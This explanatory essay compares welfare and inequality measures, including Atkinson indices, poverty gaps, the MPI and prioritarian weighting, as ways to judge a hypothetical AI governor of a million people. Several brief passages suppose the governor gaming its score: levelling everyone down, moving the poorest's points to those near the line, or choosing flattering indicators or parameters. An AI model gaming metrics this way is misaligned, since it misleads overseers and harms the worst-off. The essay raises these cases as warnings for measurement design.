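Rawls's claim about what people would choose behind the veil can be tested, at least roughly. Google DeepMind (2023) presents the veil as a way of selecting principles for AI when people disagree about values. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. The studies were "incentive-compatible", meaning that participants had a reason to choose what they actually preferred.

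Participants played a game in which each gathered wood alongside three computer players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. An AI assistant could help, and the participant chose the principle it followed. It could either maximize the group's total harvest, which mostly meant helping players with rich fields, or help the worst-off first. Some participants knew which field they would get when they chose, and others did not.

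Participants behind the veil, who did not know their own position, told the assistant to put the worst-off first more often than those who did. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. They were also more likely to give fairness as their reason. After learning their position, they tended to stand by their choice, even when the assistant's help affected them and Weidinger and colleagues had given them a selfish reason to change it. The pattern appeared whether participants read a description of the game or played it.

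The finding about risk supports Rawls's 1974 position. If people had favoured the worst-off only because they feared being among them, the most cautious participants should have accounted for most of the effect.

The veil of ignorance experiment is weaker evidence for maximin, because participants chose between only two principles, and someone who gives the worse-off a little extra weight could pick the same option as a strict follower of maximin. Separating these two views would require an assistant that offered the poorest player a tiny benefit at a huge loss to the rest. Nobody in the game faced anything like a fall from 60 to 10 either. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they studied AI only as an assistant in a harvesting scenario and would like to see the experiment repeated in a wide range of cultures.

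### Finding the bottom in real data

The lowest figure in a survey is often an error. A clerk drops a digit, someone misunderstands the question, or a household reports on a week when it bought almost nothing. A few such mistakes hardly change the mean, but just one can become the minimum.

Random error also tends to lower the minimum as more people are measured, so better coverage can make a country look worse even though nobody's life has changed. Suppose everyone's true score is 70 and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest measured score would typically be about 54 among 1,000 people and about 46 in a census of one million.

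Martin Ravallion, an economist who spent much of his career at the World Bank, tackled this problem in *Are the World's Poorest Being Left Behind?* (2016). He wanted to estimate the consumption floor, the lowest level of consumption at which people in the developing world lastingly live. Instead of trusting the lowest record, he treated everyone below a threshold z as possibly the poorest. In his main version the probability is highest at the bottom and falls in a straight line to zero at z. The expected floor is then a weighted mean:

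floor = Σ yᵢ(1 − yᵢ/z) / Σ (1 − yᵢ/z)

where yᵢ is a person's observed consumption and both sums run over everyone below z. For 1981 to 2011 he put the floor at about half of the $1.25 a day that then served as the international poverty line. It had risen only modestly, even though average consumption had grown and far fewer people lived near the floor. Judged by the mean or by the number of poor people, those decades were a success, but the very poorest had gained little.

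In the example society, with z set at 50, the formula gives a floor of 10. If a clerk wrongly enters one extra person at 0, the minimum drops to 0, but the estimated floor falls only to 9.999. If ten people really are at 0, the estimated floor is still about 9.99. Ravallion's method protects against bad records by averaging over the poor, but that average can hide a small group who are much worse off than the other poor.

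Publishing a minimum also raises a privacy problem. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies how an agency could distribute aid under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data hardly alters the published results. A standard way to provide this guarantee is to add random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the figure. In the example society, one person can move the mean by at most 0.0001 points, so very little noise is enough. But a single person at zero brings the minimum to zero whatever everyone else's data look like, so one person can move it by up to 100 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that much noise would obscure the result.

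Jacobsen and Kohli have the agency maximise total welfare for this reason, and they leave private methods for the minimum to later work. They do not prove that no such method could be useful. Publishing the exact minimum instead would reveal one person's score, and neighbours or officials might work out whose it was. Jacobsen and Kohli note that even receiving poverty relief can expose people to shame or jealousy, and exposure could be far more dangerous for a dissenter. Counts are much easier to protect. One person can change the number of people below 20 by at most one, so a statistics office could add noise of a few dozen people to the 10,000 and the published figure would still be alarming.

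## The case for giving extra weight to the worse-off

Someone can reject maximin and still feel that the mean makes too little of the 10,000 people at 10. Prioritarianism, the view that a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it, lies between the two. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991, approaches it through a dilemma of Thomas Nagel's. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and the other with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts rough numbers on the choice:

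| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the sum is higher. A follower of maximin chooses the city, and would still choose it if the suburb gave the first child a thousand points. For a prioritarian, the second child's one point counts for more than any single point of the first child's, but five points may still outweigh it. Parfit's definition leaves open how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and he thinks people have to use their judgement.

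The points measure benefits to a person, not money, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits someone exactly as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Utilitarians already have a reason to give money to the poor, because the poor benefit more from it. Prioritarians also hold that the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. As Parfit puts it, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance".

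### Priority without equality

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, also want to help the worse-off, but many want this because they think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care only about how badly off each person is. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian would give the 10,000 just as much priority if the other 990,000 did not exist.

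Egalitarians and prioritarians often recommend the same thing for different reasons. Parfit imagines a world in which half of humanity has a well-being level of 100 and half has 200, and neither half knows the other exists. Many people would prefer everyone to be at 145, although the average would be lower. An egalitarian says the inequality is bad, even though it can cause no envy or conflict. A prioritarian says the 45 points gained by people at 100 matter more than the 55 points lost by people at 200.

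Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree when greater equality helps nobody. Suppose a disaster reduced the 990,000 people in the example society from 70 to 10. Inequality would vanish, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say the disaster made things better in one respect. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. He finds it hard to believe that blinding the sighted would be in any way good if it did nothing for the blind. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see no value in a loss that benefits no one.

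Egalitarians usually value wellbeing too, so they can call the disaster terrible all things considered. Parfit (2012) denies that this is enough, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* gives a more direct egalitarian reply. It argues that the objection assumes nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and it rejects that assumption. It would be bad in one respect if the wicked fared better than saints, even if this were worse for nobody. If desert can matter in this way, so can equality. Temkin's reply probably won't persuade anyone who finds levelling down absurd, but it shows that the objection needs a premise with awkward consequences.

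Parfit also describes egalitarians who object to an inequality only if someone did wrong in producing or maintaining it. They too can say that levelling down achieves nothing good. To them, it matters whether the governor or a disease made the 10,000 worse off, whereas a prioritarian who ranks outcomes would give the loss the same weight in either case.

An AI governor told to minimise an inequality statistic could get a perfect score by ruining everyone equally, but doing so would lower its score if it were told to maximise a total that gives extra weight to the worse-off.

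### From transfers to a formula

Suppose person i is worse off than person j, so that uᵢ < uⱼ. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, society becomes better if δ points move from j to i without loss, where δ is no more than half the gap between them, and everyone else is unaffected.

In the example society, moving 10 points from someone at 70 to someone at 10 leaves them at 60 and 20. The mean stays the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Pigou-Dalton is much weaker than Hammond equity, since it covers only cases where the worse-off person gains everything that the better-off person loses.

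A prioritarian satisfies it by adding up transformed levels of wellbeing,

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)

where f rises with wellbeing, but more and more slowly. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of such functions in 1970, originally for incomes:

f(u) = u^(1−ε) / (1 − ε) if ε is not 1

f(u) = ln(u) if ε = 1

The number ε is the inequality aversion. The value of a small gain to someone at level u is proportional to u^(−ε), so at ε = 0 every point counts the same. At ε = 1 a point for someone at 10 counts seven times as much as a point for someone at 70, and at ε = 2 it counts 49 times as much. Multiplying everyone's level by the same factor never changes how these functions rank two societies, so it makes no difference whether incomes are in dollars or cents.

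The total W is hard to interpret, because a sum of logarithms means little to most people. Atkinson converted it into the equally distributed equivalent, written ξ here. This is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution:

N × f(ξ) = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)

Solving for ξ gives

ξ = [(1/N) × (u₁^(1−ε) + … + u_N^(1−ε))]^(1/(1−ε)) if ε is not 1

ξ = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N)^(1/N) if ε = 1

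These are the power means in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, with q = 1 − ε, and they approach maximin as ε grows very large. The Atkinson index then compares ξ with the mean μ:

A = 1 − ξ/μ

If the Atkinson inequality index, A, is 0.2, society could give up 20 per cent of its total and be no worse off, provided it shared the rest equally. Levelling everyone down to the position of the worst-off would bring A to zero, but it would also lower ξ, the amount per person that, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual distribution. A governor's score should therefore be ξ rather than A.

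### What the weights do to the example society

At ε = 2 the equally distributed equivalent is

ξ = 1 / (0.99/70 + 0.01/10) = 66.0

so the later state is as good as one in which everyone stands at 66. That is above the starting level of 60, and the governor passes. Other values of ε give other results. The last column shows how many people must rise from 60 to 70 to make up for one person's fall from 60 to 10.

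| ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index | Rises that offset one fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 69.4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 68.7 | 0.011 | 12 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 0.048 | 35 |
| 2.8 | about 60 | 0.14 | 99 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 0.17 | 132 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 0.55 | about 2,800 |

For every person who became worse off, 99 became better off, so the governor passes until one loss counts for more than 99 gains, at an ε of about 2.8. At ε = 2, a prioritarian counts a point at the bottom as worth 49 points at the top, but must still judge the later society better than the earlier one.

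The weights do make the harm more visible. If the 10,000 had risen to 70 like everyone else, ξ would be 70 at every value of ε. Their ruin lowers the mean by 0.6 points, but it lowers ξ by 4 points at ε = 2 and by more than 12 at ε = 3. A prioritarian who compares the result with what the governor could have achieved, rather than with the past, will therefore be much less satisfied than a utilitarian.

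The weighted average still dilutes harm to a small group. If only 1,000 people had fallen to 10, the governor would pass until ε reached about 4.3. With 100 victims the threshold would be about 5.8, and with one victim about 8.5. For any fixed ε, enough modest gains outweigh one person's ruin, so a prioritarian has the same basic problem as a utilitarian, although more gains are needed to outweigh the harm.

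### Choosing ε

The economist Arthur Okun suggested a way to think about the choice in the 1970s. Imagine carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and ask how much may leak before the trip stops being worthwhile. If one person has twice as much as another, a small transfer between them breaks even when the share that arrives is

2^(−ε)

At ε = 1 half may leak away, at ε = 2 three quarters, and at ε = 3 seven eighths. Someone at the critical value of 2.8 would just about take seven small units from a person at 20 to give one to a person at 10. Anyone who would refuse that transfer as too wasteful should also approve of the governor in the example, on this formula. Nagel's dilemma works as a similar test, because choosing the city implies an ε of at least 1.9 with Parfit's numbers. (Parfit warned that such figures look more precise than anything we could know about how well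 off people are.)

Answers about money don't carry over to wellbeing. A utilitarian who believes that utility rises with the logarithm of income will rank income distributions exactly as ε = 1 does, without giving anyone priority. On a scale of wellbeing, which already accounts for the falling value of extra money, the same person's ε is 0. Economists also sometimes infer ε from how steeply a country's taxes rise with income, but this method depends on the same assumptions about what money is worth to people, and shows at most what past legislators were willing to accept.

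Giving extra weight to the worse-off also requires choosing a period over which to compare people. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off at a given time from people who are worse off over their whole lives. In a survey of this year's incomes, a medical student may have the same income as someone who has been poor for decades, and a high ε would give both the same large weight. Parfit sets the problem aside by assuming that the same people are worse off in both senses, but a statistics office cannot assume this.

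No calculation can settle which value of ε is right, but an AI governor's reports could state the value at which the verdict changes. People could then argue about whether 2.8 is too high or too low, which seems better than letting the governor or its designers pick the value that makes the governor look good.

### Risks to one person

Another way to find ε is to ask people which gambles they would accept for themselves. This assumes that a possible loss in one person's life matters in the same way as an actual difference between two people. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) argues that the two matter differently, and that this is a reason to reject prioritarianism.

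To illustrate their objection, suppose a patient has an even chance of ending up at 70 or at 10, and a doctor must choose a treatment before anyone knows which. The first treatment would add 12 points to the good outcome, and the second would add 10 points to the bad one. The expected gains are 6 and 5 points, so the first treatment is better for the patient. But a prioritarian who weights outcomes prefers the second even at ε = 1, because its points would come at a lower level. The doctor would then be choosing the worse treatment for the patient, even though nobody else's interests are at stake.

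Now suppose there are two patients, one certain to be at 70 and the other certain to be at 10. Here it seems right to give the smaller benefit to the patient at 10, who has a claim against someone much better off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think prioritarians cannot explain why the two cases differ. Their objection is a version of Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons, which many had adopted prioritarianism to escape.

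Thomas Porter replies, in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He concedes that it may disregard the unity of a single person's life, but argues that this is not a straightforward objection to a view about distribution among several people. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has developed prioritarianism into a method for judging policy, applies the weights to how lives turn out. He accepts that this sometimes overrules what everyone would have preferred in advance.

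That position has some appeal for a governor of a million people. If everyone took a 1 per cent risk of falling to 10, the governor would know that about 10,000 people would be ruined, and not knowing which ones hardly makes the losses smaller. But the objection is still strong where everyone shares a risk in advance, as with a vaccine that very rarely injures someone. A governor with a high ε might withhold the vaccine from people who would all sensibly want it.

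The comparison with egalitarianism also remains open. Otsuka describes a case where prioritarians can explain an intuitive judgement that egalitarians seem unable to. O'Brien (2026) challenges this apparent difference in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*.

### What other inequality statistics react to

Governments more often publish statistics that don't mention ε at all. The most familiar is the Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the mean:

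G = (1 / (2N²μ)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|

With only two levels, the Gini equals the lower group's share of the population minus its share of the total. In the example society that is 0.01 − 0.0014, or about 0.009. If everyone else is equal, 1 per cent of people at the bottom cannot raise the Gini by more than 0.01, however badly they fare.

The effect of a transfer on the Gini depends on how many people have incomes between those of the giver and the receiver. In a typical country most people are near the middle, so the Gini reacts most to changes there. It also doesn't show how rich a country is, as the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* points out.

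The Theil index reacts to proportional gaps instead:

T = (1/N) × Σᵢ (uᵢ/μ) × ln(uᵢ/μ)

Moving a small sum from someone at 20 to someone at 10 lowers it by as much as moving the same sum from someone at 140 to someone at 70. Its main attraction is that it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. If s_g is group g's share of the total, μ_g its mean and T_g the Theil index inside it, then

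T = Σ s_g × T_g + Σ s_g × ln(μ_g/μ)

In the example society, T is about 0.0058. If the two groups are the 10,000 and everyone else, all of the inequality lies between the groups. But if an official compares the 100,000 unskilled workers, 90,000 of whom have risen to 70, with the rest of the population, only about 6 per cent of the inequality lies between the groups, and the official could truthfully report that class explains almost none of it. The split therefore helps to find a neglected group only if someone has already separated roughly that group from the rest of the population.

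Ratios compare the top of the distribution with the bottom. One common ratio divides the income at the 90th percentile by the income at the 10th, and another divides the richest tenth's share of total income by the share of the poorest 40 per cent.

| Statistic | Everyone equal | Example society |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.009 |
| Theil index | 0 | 0.006 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0 | 0.011 |
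| 90th percentile / 10th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Top tenth's share / bottom 40 per cent's share | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The percentile ratio doesn't change, because the person at the 10th percentile is at 70. The World Bank has also tracked how fast incomes grow among the poorest 40 per cent. Here that group's average has risen 14 per cent, from 60 to 68.5, compared with 16 per cent for the whole population. The 10,000 make up only a fortieth of the group. The World Bank notes that this measure ignores inequality within the group and gives its richer members more weight than its poorer ones.

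### The UN's inequality-adjusted index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, or HDI, which combines a country's lifespan, education and income into a score between 0 and 1. Its Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, the IHDI, reduces each of the three parts by an Atkinson index with ε = 1 and then takes their geometric mean:

IHDI = [(1 − A_life) × I_life × (1 − A_edu) × I_edu × (1 − A_inc) × I_inc]^(1/3)

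UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025) gives the world's 2023 HDI as 0.756 before adjusting for inequality and 0.590 after, a loss of 22 per cent. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

South Africa and Mongolia show how much the adjustment can matter. Their HDI scores for 2023 are almost the same.

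| | HDI | Loss in lifespan | Loss in education | Loss in income | IHDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.741 | 19.8% | 17.3% | 59.9% | 0.476 |
| Mongolia | 0.747 | 8.8% | 11.9% | 19.2% | 0.647 |

South Africa falls 29 places in UNDP's human development ranking once the ranking is adjusted for inequality, mainly because of income inequality. The poorest 40 per cent of its people receive 7.2 per cent of income, and the richest tenth receive 50.5 per cent. Singapore falls 19 places and Uruguay and Bhutan fall 10 each, though all three score well on Millemaci and colleagues' index of long-term benevolence.

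So the index does reflect inequality that affects a large part of a country, but it would barely reflect the inequality in the example society. If lifespan, education and income were all distributed like the example's wellbeing, the overall loss would be 1.1 per cent. The smallest overall loss in the 2023 table is Slovenia's, at 4.9 per cent, so the society with 10,000 ruined people would rank as more equal than every country in the table.

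Because UNDP adjusts each part separately, the IHDI also doesn't show whether the same people do badly on all three. In one country, the same 10,000 people might die young, get no schooling and have almost no income. In another, each of these losses might fall on a different 10,000 people. The two countries get the same IHDI if the numbers within each part match. A persecuted minority would look more like the first case, which the index cannot distinguish from the second. The table also has no IHDI for some countries, among them Saudi Arabia, Cuba and Eritrea.

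### The World Bank's Prosperity Gap

The Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach a standard of $28 a day. The World Bank first set the standard at $25 in 2017 prices, which World Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* describes as close to a typical income in a country that has just reached high-income status. If yᵢ is a person's daily income,

gap = (1/N) × (28/y₁ + 28/y₂ + … + 28/y_N)

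Someone on $14 a day must double their income to reach $28, so they contribute a factor of 2 to the average, while someone on $7 contributes a factor of 4. The World Bank says this gives the person with half the income double the importance. That is right for equal percentage changes in income, but an extra dollar counts for nearly four times as much when it goes to the poorer person, because it lowers their factor from 4 to 3.5 and would lower the richer person's only from 2 to about 1.87.

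The formula is another form of the Atkinson approach. The average of 1/y is one divided by the harmonic mean, which is the equally distributed equivalent ξ at ε = 2, so the gap equals 28/ξ. Replacing $28 with another amount would change the scale but not how two countries rank. Their ranking does depend on the choice of ε = 2, although ε does not appear in the definition.

The World Bank puts the global gap at 4.5 in 2026, down from almost 13 in 1981. By the formula, the world's incomes are now as good as everyone living on about $6.20 a day. The gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has narrowed by barely 1 per cent a year since, according to the Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026).

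Very low records can distort a measure like this. A person on 50 cents a day contributes 56 to the average, as much as 28 people on $14, and for a person with no income the factor is infinite. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) explains that the figures combine surveys of income, mostly from rich countries, with surveys of consumption from most others. A retired person who lives on savings may have no income at all and still live comfortably. Statisticians therefore have to put some floor under the recorded incomes, and its level affects the result. (The IHDI's geometric mean has the same difficulty, since a single zero would make it zero.)

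If the example society's points were dollars a day, its gap would have narrowed from 0.47 to 0.42 under the AI governor. The governor would pass under either the UN's choice of ε = 1 or the World Bank's implicit choice of ε = 2, since both are below the critical value of 2.8.

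## The case for minimum thresholds and comparisons between groups

Means, minimums and Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent each summarize a society in one score. Many people who work with social statistics prefer to keep several numbers separate. They mostly ask whether anyone has fallen below a decent minimum and whether some groups fare much worse than others.

### Having enough

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that what matters morally is that "each should have enough", not that everyone has the same. Philosophers call this the sufficiency view. Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need five units of a medicine to live, with only 40 units available. If each person got four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Maximin can't choose between the two, because the worst-off person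 dies however the medicine is divided.

Unlike prioritarianism, the sufficiency view gives nobody extra weight once they have enough, so a millionaire gets no priority over a billionaire.

Suppose 40 points is enough in the example society. Nobody was below 40 when the AI governor took over, and now 10,000 people are. Gains for the other 990,000 cannot make up for that, whether they rise to 70 or 100, because they already had enough.

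In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*, Paula Casal (2007) separates the claim that having enough is important from the claim that nothing else about distribution matters. Hardly anyone would deny the first. But if the second were true, a governor could keep a despised minority at 41 forever while raising everyone else to 90, and nothing would be wrong with the distribution.

A more common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why a rise from 39 to 41 should matter so much more than a rise from 37 to 39. In the example society, moving the line can turn a failure into a triumph:

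| Where the line is | Share below it at the start | Share below it later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or lower | 0% | 0% |
| Above 10, up to 60 | 0% | 1% |
| Above 60, up to 70 | 100% | 1% |
| Above 70 | 100% | 100% |

Some thresholds are easier to defend than others. The medicine has a real threshold, because four units save nobody. Frankfurt suggests that people have enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be. The word "reasonable" matters because people whom a government has mistreated for decades may have learned to be content with very little.

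Where no natural line exists, an analyst can try many and see whether the result changes. In the example, any line above 10 and up to 60 gives the same result, so nobody has to defend choosing 40. Real distributions are rarely this consistent, but a country that does worse at every plausible line has a problem whichever one the analyst chooses.

### Counting people and measuring shortfalls

The simplest statistic for a floor is the headcount, the share of people below it. The headcount doesn't show how far below the line they are. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of measures in 1984 that can also show this. For a line z,

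P_α = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

where yᵢ is a person's income or wellbeing and the sum runs over everyone below z. The fraction in brackets is the person's shortfall as a share of the line. At α = 0 every poor person counts as 1, so P₀ is the headcount. P₁, the poverty gap, counts each poor person by the size of their shortfall, and P₂ squares the shortfall so that deep poverty counts for much more. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, call α a "poverty aversion" parameter. Someone with twice the shortfall counts 2^α times as much, and when α is very large only the poorest matter.

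With the line at 40, each of the 10,000 has a shortfall of 30/40, or 0.75. The headcount is 0.01, the poverty gap 0.0075 and the squared gap about 0.0056.

The choice of α matters more when some poor people are worse off than others. Suppose 5,000 people are at 10 points and another 5,000 are at 35, and the governor takes 5 points from each person at 10 and gives them to someone at 35.

| Measure | 5,000 at 10 and 5,000 at 35 | 5,000 at 5 and 5,000 at 40 |
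|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1% | 0.5% |
| Poverty gap | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Squared gap | 0.0029 | 0.0038 |

The governor has halved the poverty headcount by taking from the poorest. The poverty gap doesn't change, and the squared gap rises by about a third. A governor with a headcount target would have a reason to do something like this, because people just under the poverty line usually need the least money to cross it.

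In 1976 Sen proposed that a poverty measure should rise when a poor person gives income to a less poor one. His own measure weighted poor people by their rank, but analysts could not break it down by region, which Thorbecke needed to do to find out where the poor lived when he was studying food poverty in Kenya. Foster and colleagues devised measures for which the national figure is the average of the regional figures, weighted by population. If all 10,000 victims in the example society lived in one district of 20,000 people, the national headcount of 1 per cent would break down into 50 per cent in that district and zero everywhere else.

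All of these measures divide by the whole population. If the governor ruined only 100 people, the national headcount ratio would be 0.01 per cent, which most readers would probably take for zero. Publishing the number of people as well as the share helps.

### Counting several deprivations at once

People can also lack several things at once. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method for this, which UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre, use for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, or MPI. UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) explains how it works:

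1. Take ten indicators from the same household survey. Two concern health (undernourishment and the death of a child), two concern education (years of schooling and school attendance), and six concern the standard of living (electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and assets).
2. Set a cutoff for each indicator. A household is deprived in years of schooling, for instance, if no member who is old enough has completed six years.
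3. Give each of the three dimensions a third of the weight. Each health and education indicator then gets 1/6, and each standard-of-living indicator gets 1/18.
4. Add up the weights of a household's deprivations. The sum is the deprivation score s of everyone in it.
5. Count everyone whose score is at least 1/3 as poor, and ignore the deprivations of everyone else.
6. Work out the headcount H, which is the number of poor people q divided by the population N, and the intensity A, which is the average score of the poor. The index is their product.

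H = q/N

A = (1/q) × Σ sᵢ, summed over the poor

MPI = H × A

UNDP illustrates the method with four imaginary households.

| Household | People | Deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A child has died; solid cooking fuel | 4/18 = 22.2% | No |
| 2 | 7 | A child has died; too little schooling; a child out of school; no electricity; no safe water; solid cooking fuel; few assets | 13/18 = 72.2% | Yes |
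| 3 | 5 | Someone undernourished; no electricity; poor sanitation; no safe water; solid cooking fuel | 7/18 = 38.9% | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | A child has died; too little schooling; no electricity; solid cooking fuel; few assets | 9/18 = 50.0% | Yes |

Sixteen of the 20 people are poor, so the headcount, H, is 0.80. Their average deprivation score is 56.3 per cent, and the MPI is 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450. If household 2 got electricity, the headcount would still be 0.80, but the MPI would fall to 0.431. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues count this as an advantage over the headcount, which doesn't change when poor people become less deprived but stay poor.

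The cutoff of one third still has odd effects. Household 1 has lost a child, yet it adds nothing to the index. UNDP also uses other cutoffs, labelling people with scores from a fifth to a third "vulnerable" and those with scores of at least a half severely poor. The one-third cutoff also makes some help look better than it is. Electricity and safe water for household 2 would lower the MPI by 0.039. The same help for household 3 would lower it by 0.097, although household 3 is smaller and much less deprived. Household 3's score would drop below a third, so its remaining deprivations would no longer count, even though somebody in it doesn't get enough to eat.

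Unlike the inequality-adjusted HDI, the MPI reflects whether hardships fall on the same people. If the same 10,000 people in the example society had all ten deprivations, the MPI would be 0.01. If each deprivation fell on a different 10,000 people, nobody would reach the cutoff and the MPI would be zero.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) classifies 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries as poor, or 18.9 per cent. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update, on a like-for-like basis. But 15.8 million of that increase comes from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who are poor fell while their number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty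 declined. Whether those governments did well depends on whether one judges them by the share or the number.

None of the MPI's ten indicators covers liberty or violence. If the governor jailed dissenters whose families still had food, schooling and electricity, the MPI would not change. The method could include both, since Alkire and colleagues leave the indicators, weights and cutoffs to the user. OPHI's *Gross National Happiness* describes how Bhutan applies the method to an index of happiness. But a governor that chose its own indicators could leave out whatever it did badly.

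### An average with a floor under it

A floor doesn't have to replace the average. A governor could raise the average as far as it can without letting anyone fall below the floor:

maximise (u₁ + … + u_N)/N, provided that every uᵢ is at least f

where f is the floor. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer let people choose between principles of justice, most groups chose this one for incomes. In the experiments they describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992), small groups, mostly of students, discussed four principles without knowing which income they would get. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a floor, or maximise the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Each group tried to agree unanimously, and then its members drew their incomes at random and received real money accordingly.

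In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, about three quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a floor. Most of the others preferred the plain average or a limit on the income gap, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the principle Rawls expected people to choose. These results suggest that many participants who put the worst-off first in Google DeepMind's harvesting game would have accepted a floor if the game had offered one.

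The results have limits, though. A group that has to agree unanimously may drift towards a compromise, and a floor under an average is an obvious one. The sums were small, so nobody risked ruin. The groups also had to agree on a floor in dollars, and the experiments don't show which floor is right.

In the example society, the right choice depends on where the floor f is set. If f is 40, the governor must not bring about the later state when it could leave everyone at 60. If f is 5, it should bring about the later state, because the average is higher and nobody is below 5.

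An absolute floor also fails when no policy can bring everyone up to it. If one person has an untreatable illness that will always keep them below the floor of 40, every available policy breaks the rule, so the rule can't rank them. The governor could minimise the squared shortfalls instead, but it would again be trading one person's shortfall against another's.

### Comparing groups

The 10,000 may share a trait such as a language or a religion, which a headcount does not show. The development economist Frances Stewart argues in *Horizontal Inequalities* (2002) that economists had concentrated on "vertical" inequality, between richer and poorer individuals or households, and had neglected "horizontal" inequality, between groups with a shared identity. She includes political power in horizontal inequality, as well as incomes, jobs and services.

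Stewart gives several reasons why horizontal inequality matters. Many people can't or don't want to leave their ethnic group, so they can't escape its disadvantages by working harder. Their self-respect depends partly on how others treat the group. Leaders can also use a shared grievance to mobilise people for violence, which is harder when the poor have little in common except poverty. After deadly riots in 1969, Malaysia's government set out to narrow the gap between Malays and the richer Chinese minority, and Stewart credits this policy with helping to keep the peace.

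If the 10,000 are a distinct group in the example society, the gap between the group averages is

70 − 10 = 60 points

while the headcount is only 1 per cent and the Gini coefficient about 0.009. The gap would still be 60 if the group had only 100 members, so being few does not hide them. But for that reason the gap doesn't show how many people suffer. It would also disappear if everyone else fell to 10, so a judge should look at the levels too.

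As with the Theil index, the groups have to match the people harmed fairly closely. If the victims make up a share s of their group and its other members are at 70, the gap shrinks to 60 × s. The 10,000 victims are a tenth of the 100,000 unskilled workers, so comparing classes would show a gap of only 6 points.

In 2015 the member states of the United Nations promised to "leave no one behind" in the Sustainable Development Goals. One target was to make much more data available by 2020, broken down by income, gender, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location. They have made clear progress on location and age. The 2026 edition of the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) covers 1,360 regions in 100 countries, and UNDP can report that more than half of the poor are children and more than eight in ten live in rural areas.

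Data on ethnicity are much scarcer. In 2021, UNDP and OPHI could break the index down by ethnicity, race or caste for only 41 of 109 countries. In Bolivia, indigenous people made up about 44 per cent of the population but about 75 per cent of the poor. A comparison of regions would show only part of this gap.

Some governments don't ask about ethnicity or religion because they would rather not know the answer. Others have better reasons, such as the risk that the records will be misused. During the Second World War, Dutch population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. An AI governor that keeps a list of a minority's members can use it to help them or to persecute them.

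### Which groups?

A statistics office can compare men with women and one region with another, but harm may fall on older women of one minority in one region. With ten yes-or-no traits, an analyst can define a subgroup by requiring yes, requiring no or accepting either for each trait. That gives

3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048

subgroups, after leaving out the one that contains everybody. Suppose the governor treats them all alike and a statistician tests each one at the usual 5 per cent level, so that each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. On average about 2,950 subgroups will then look as if the governor had treated them differently.

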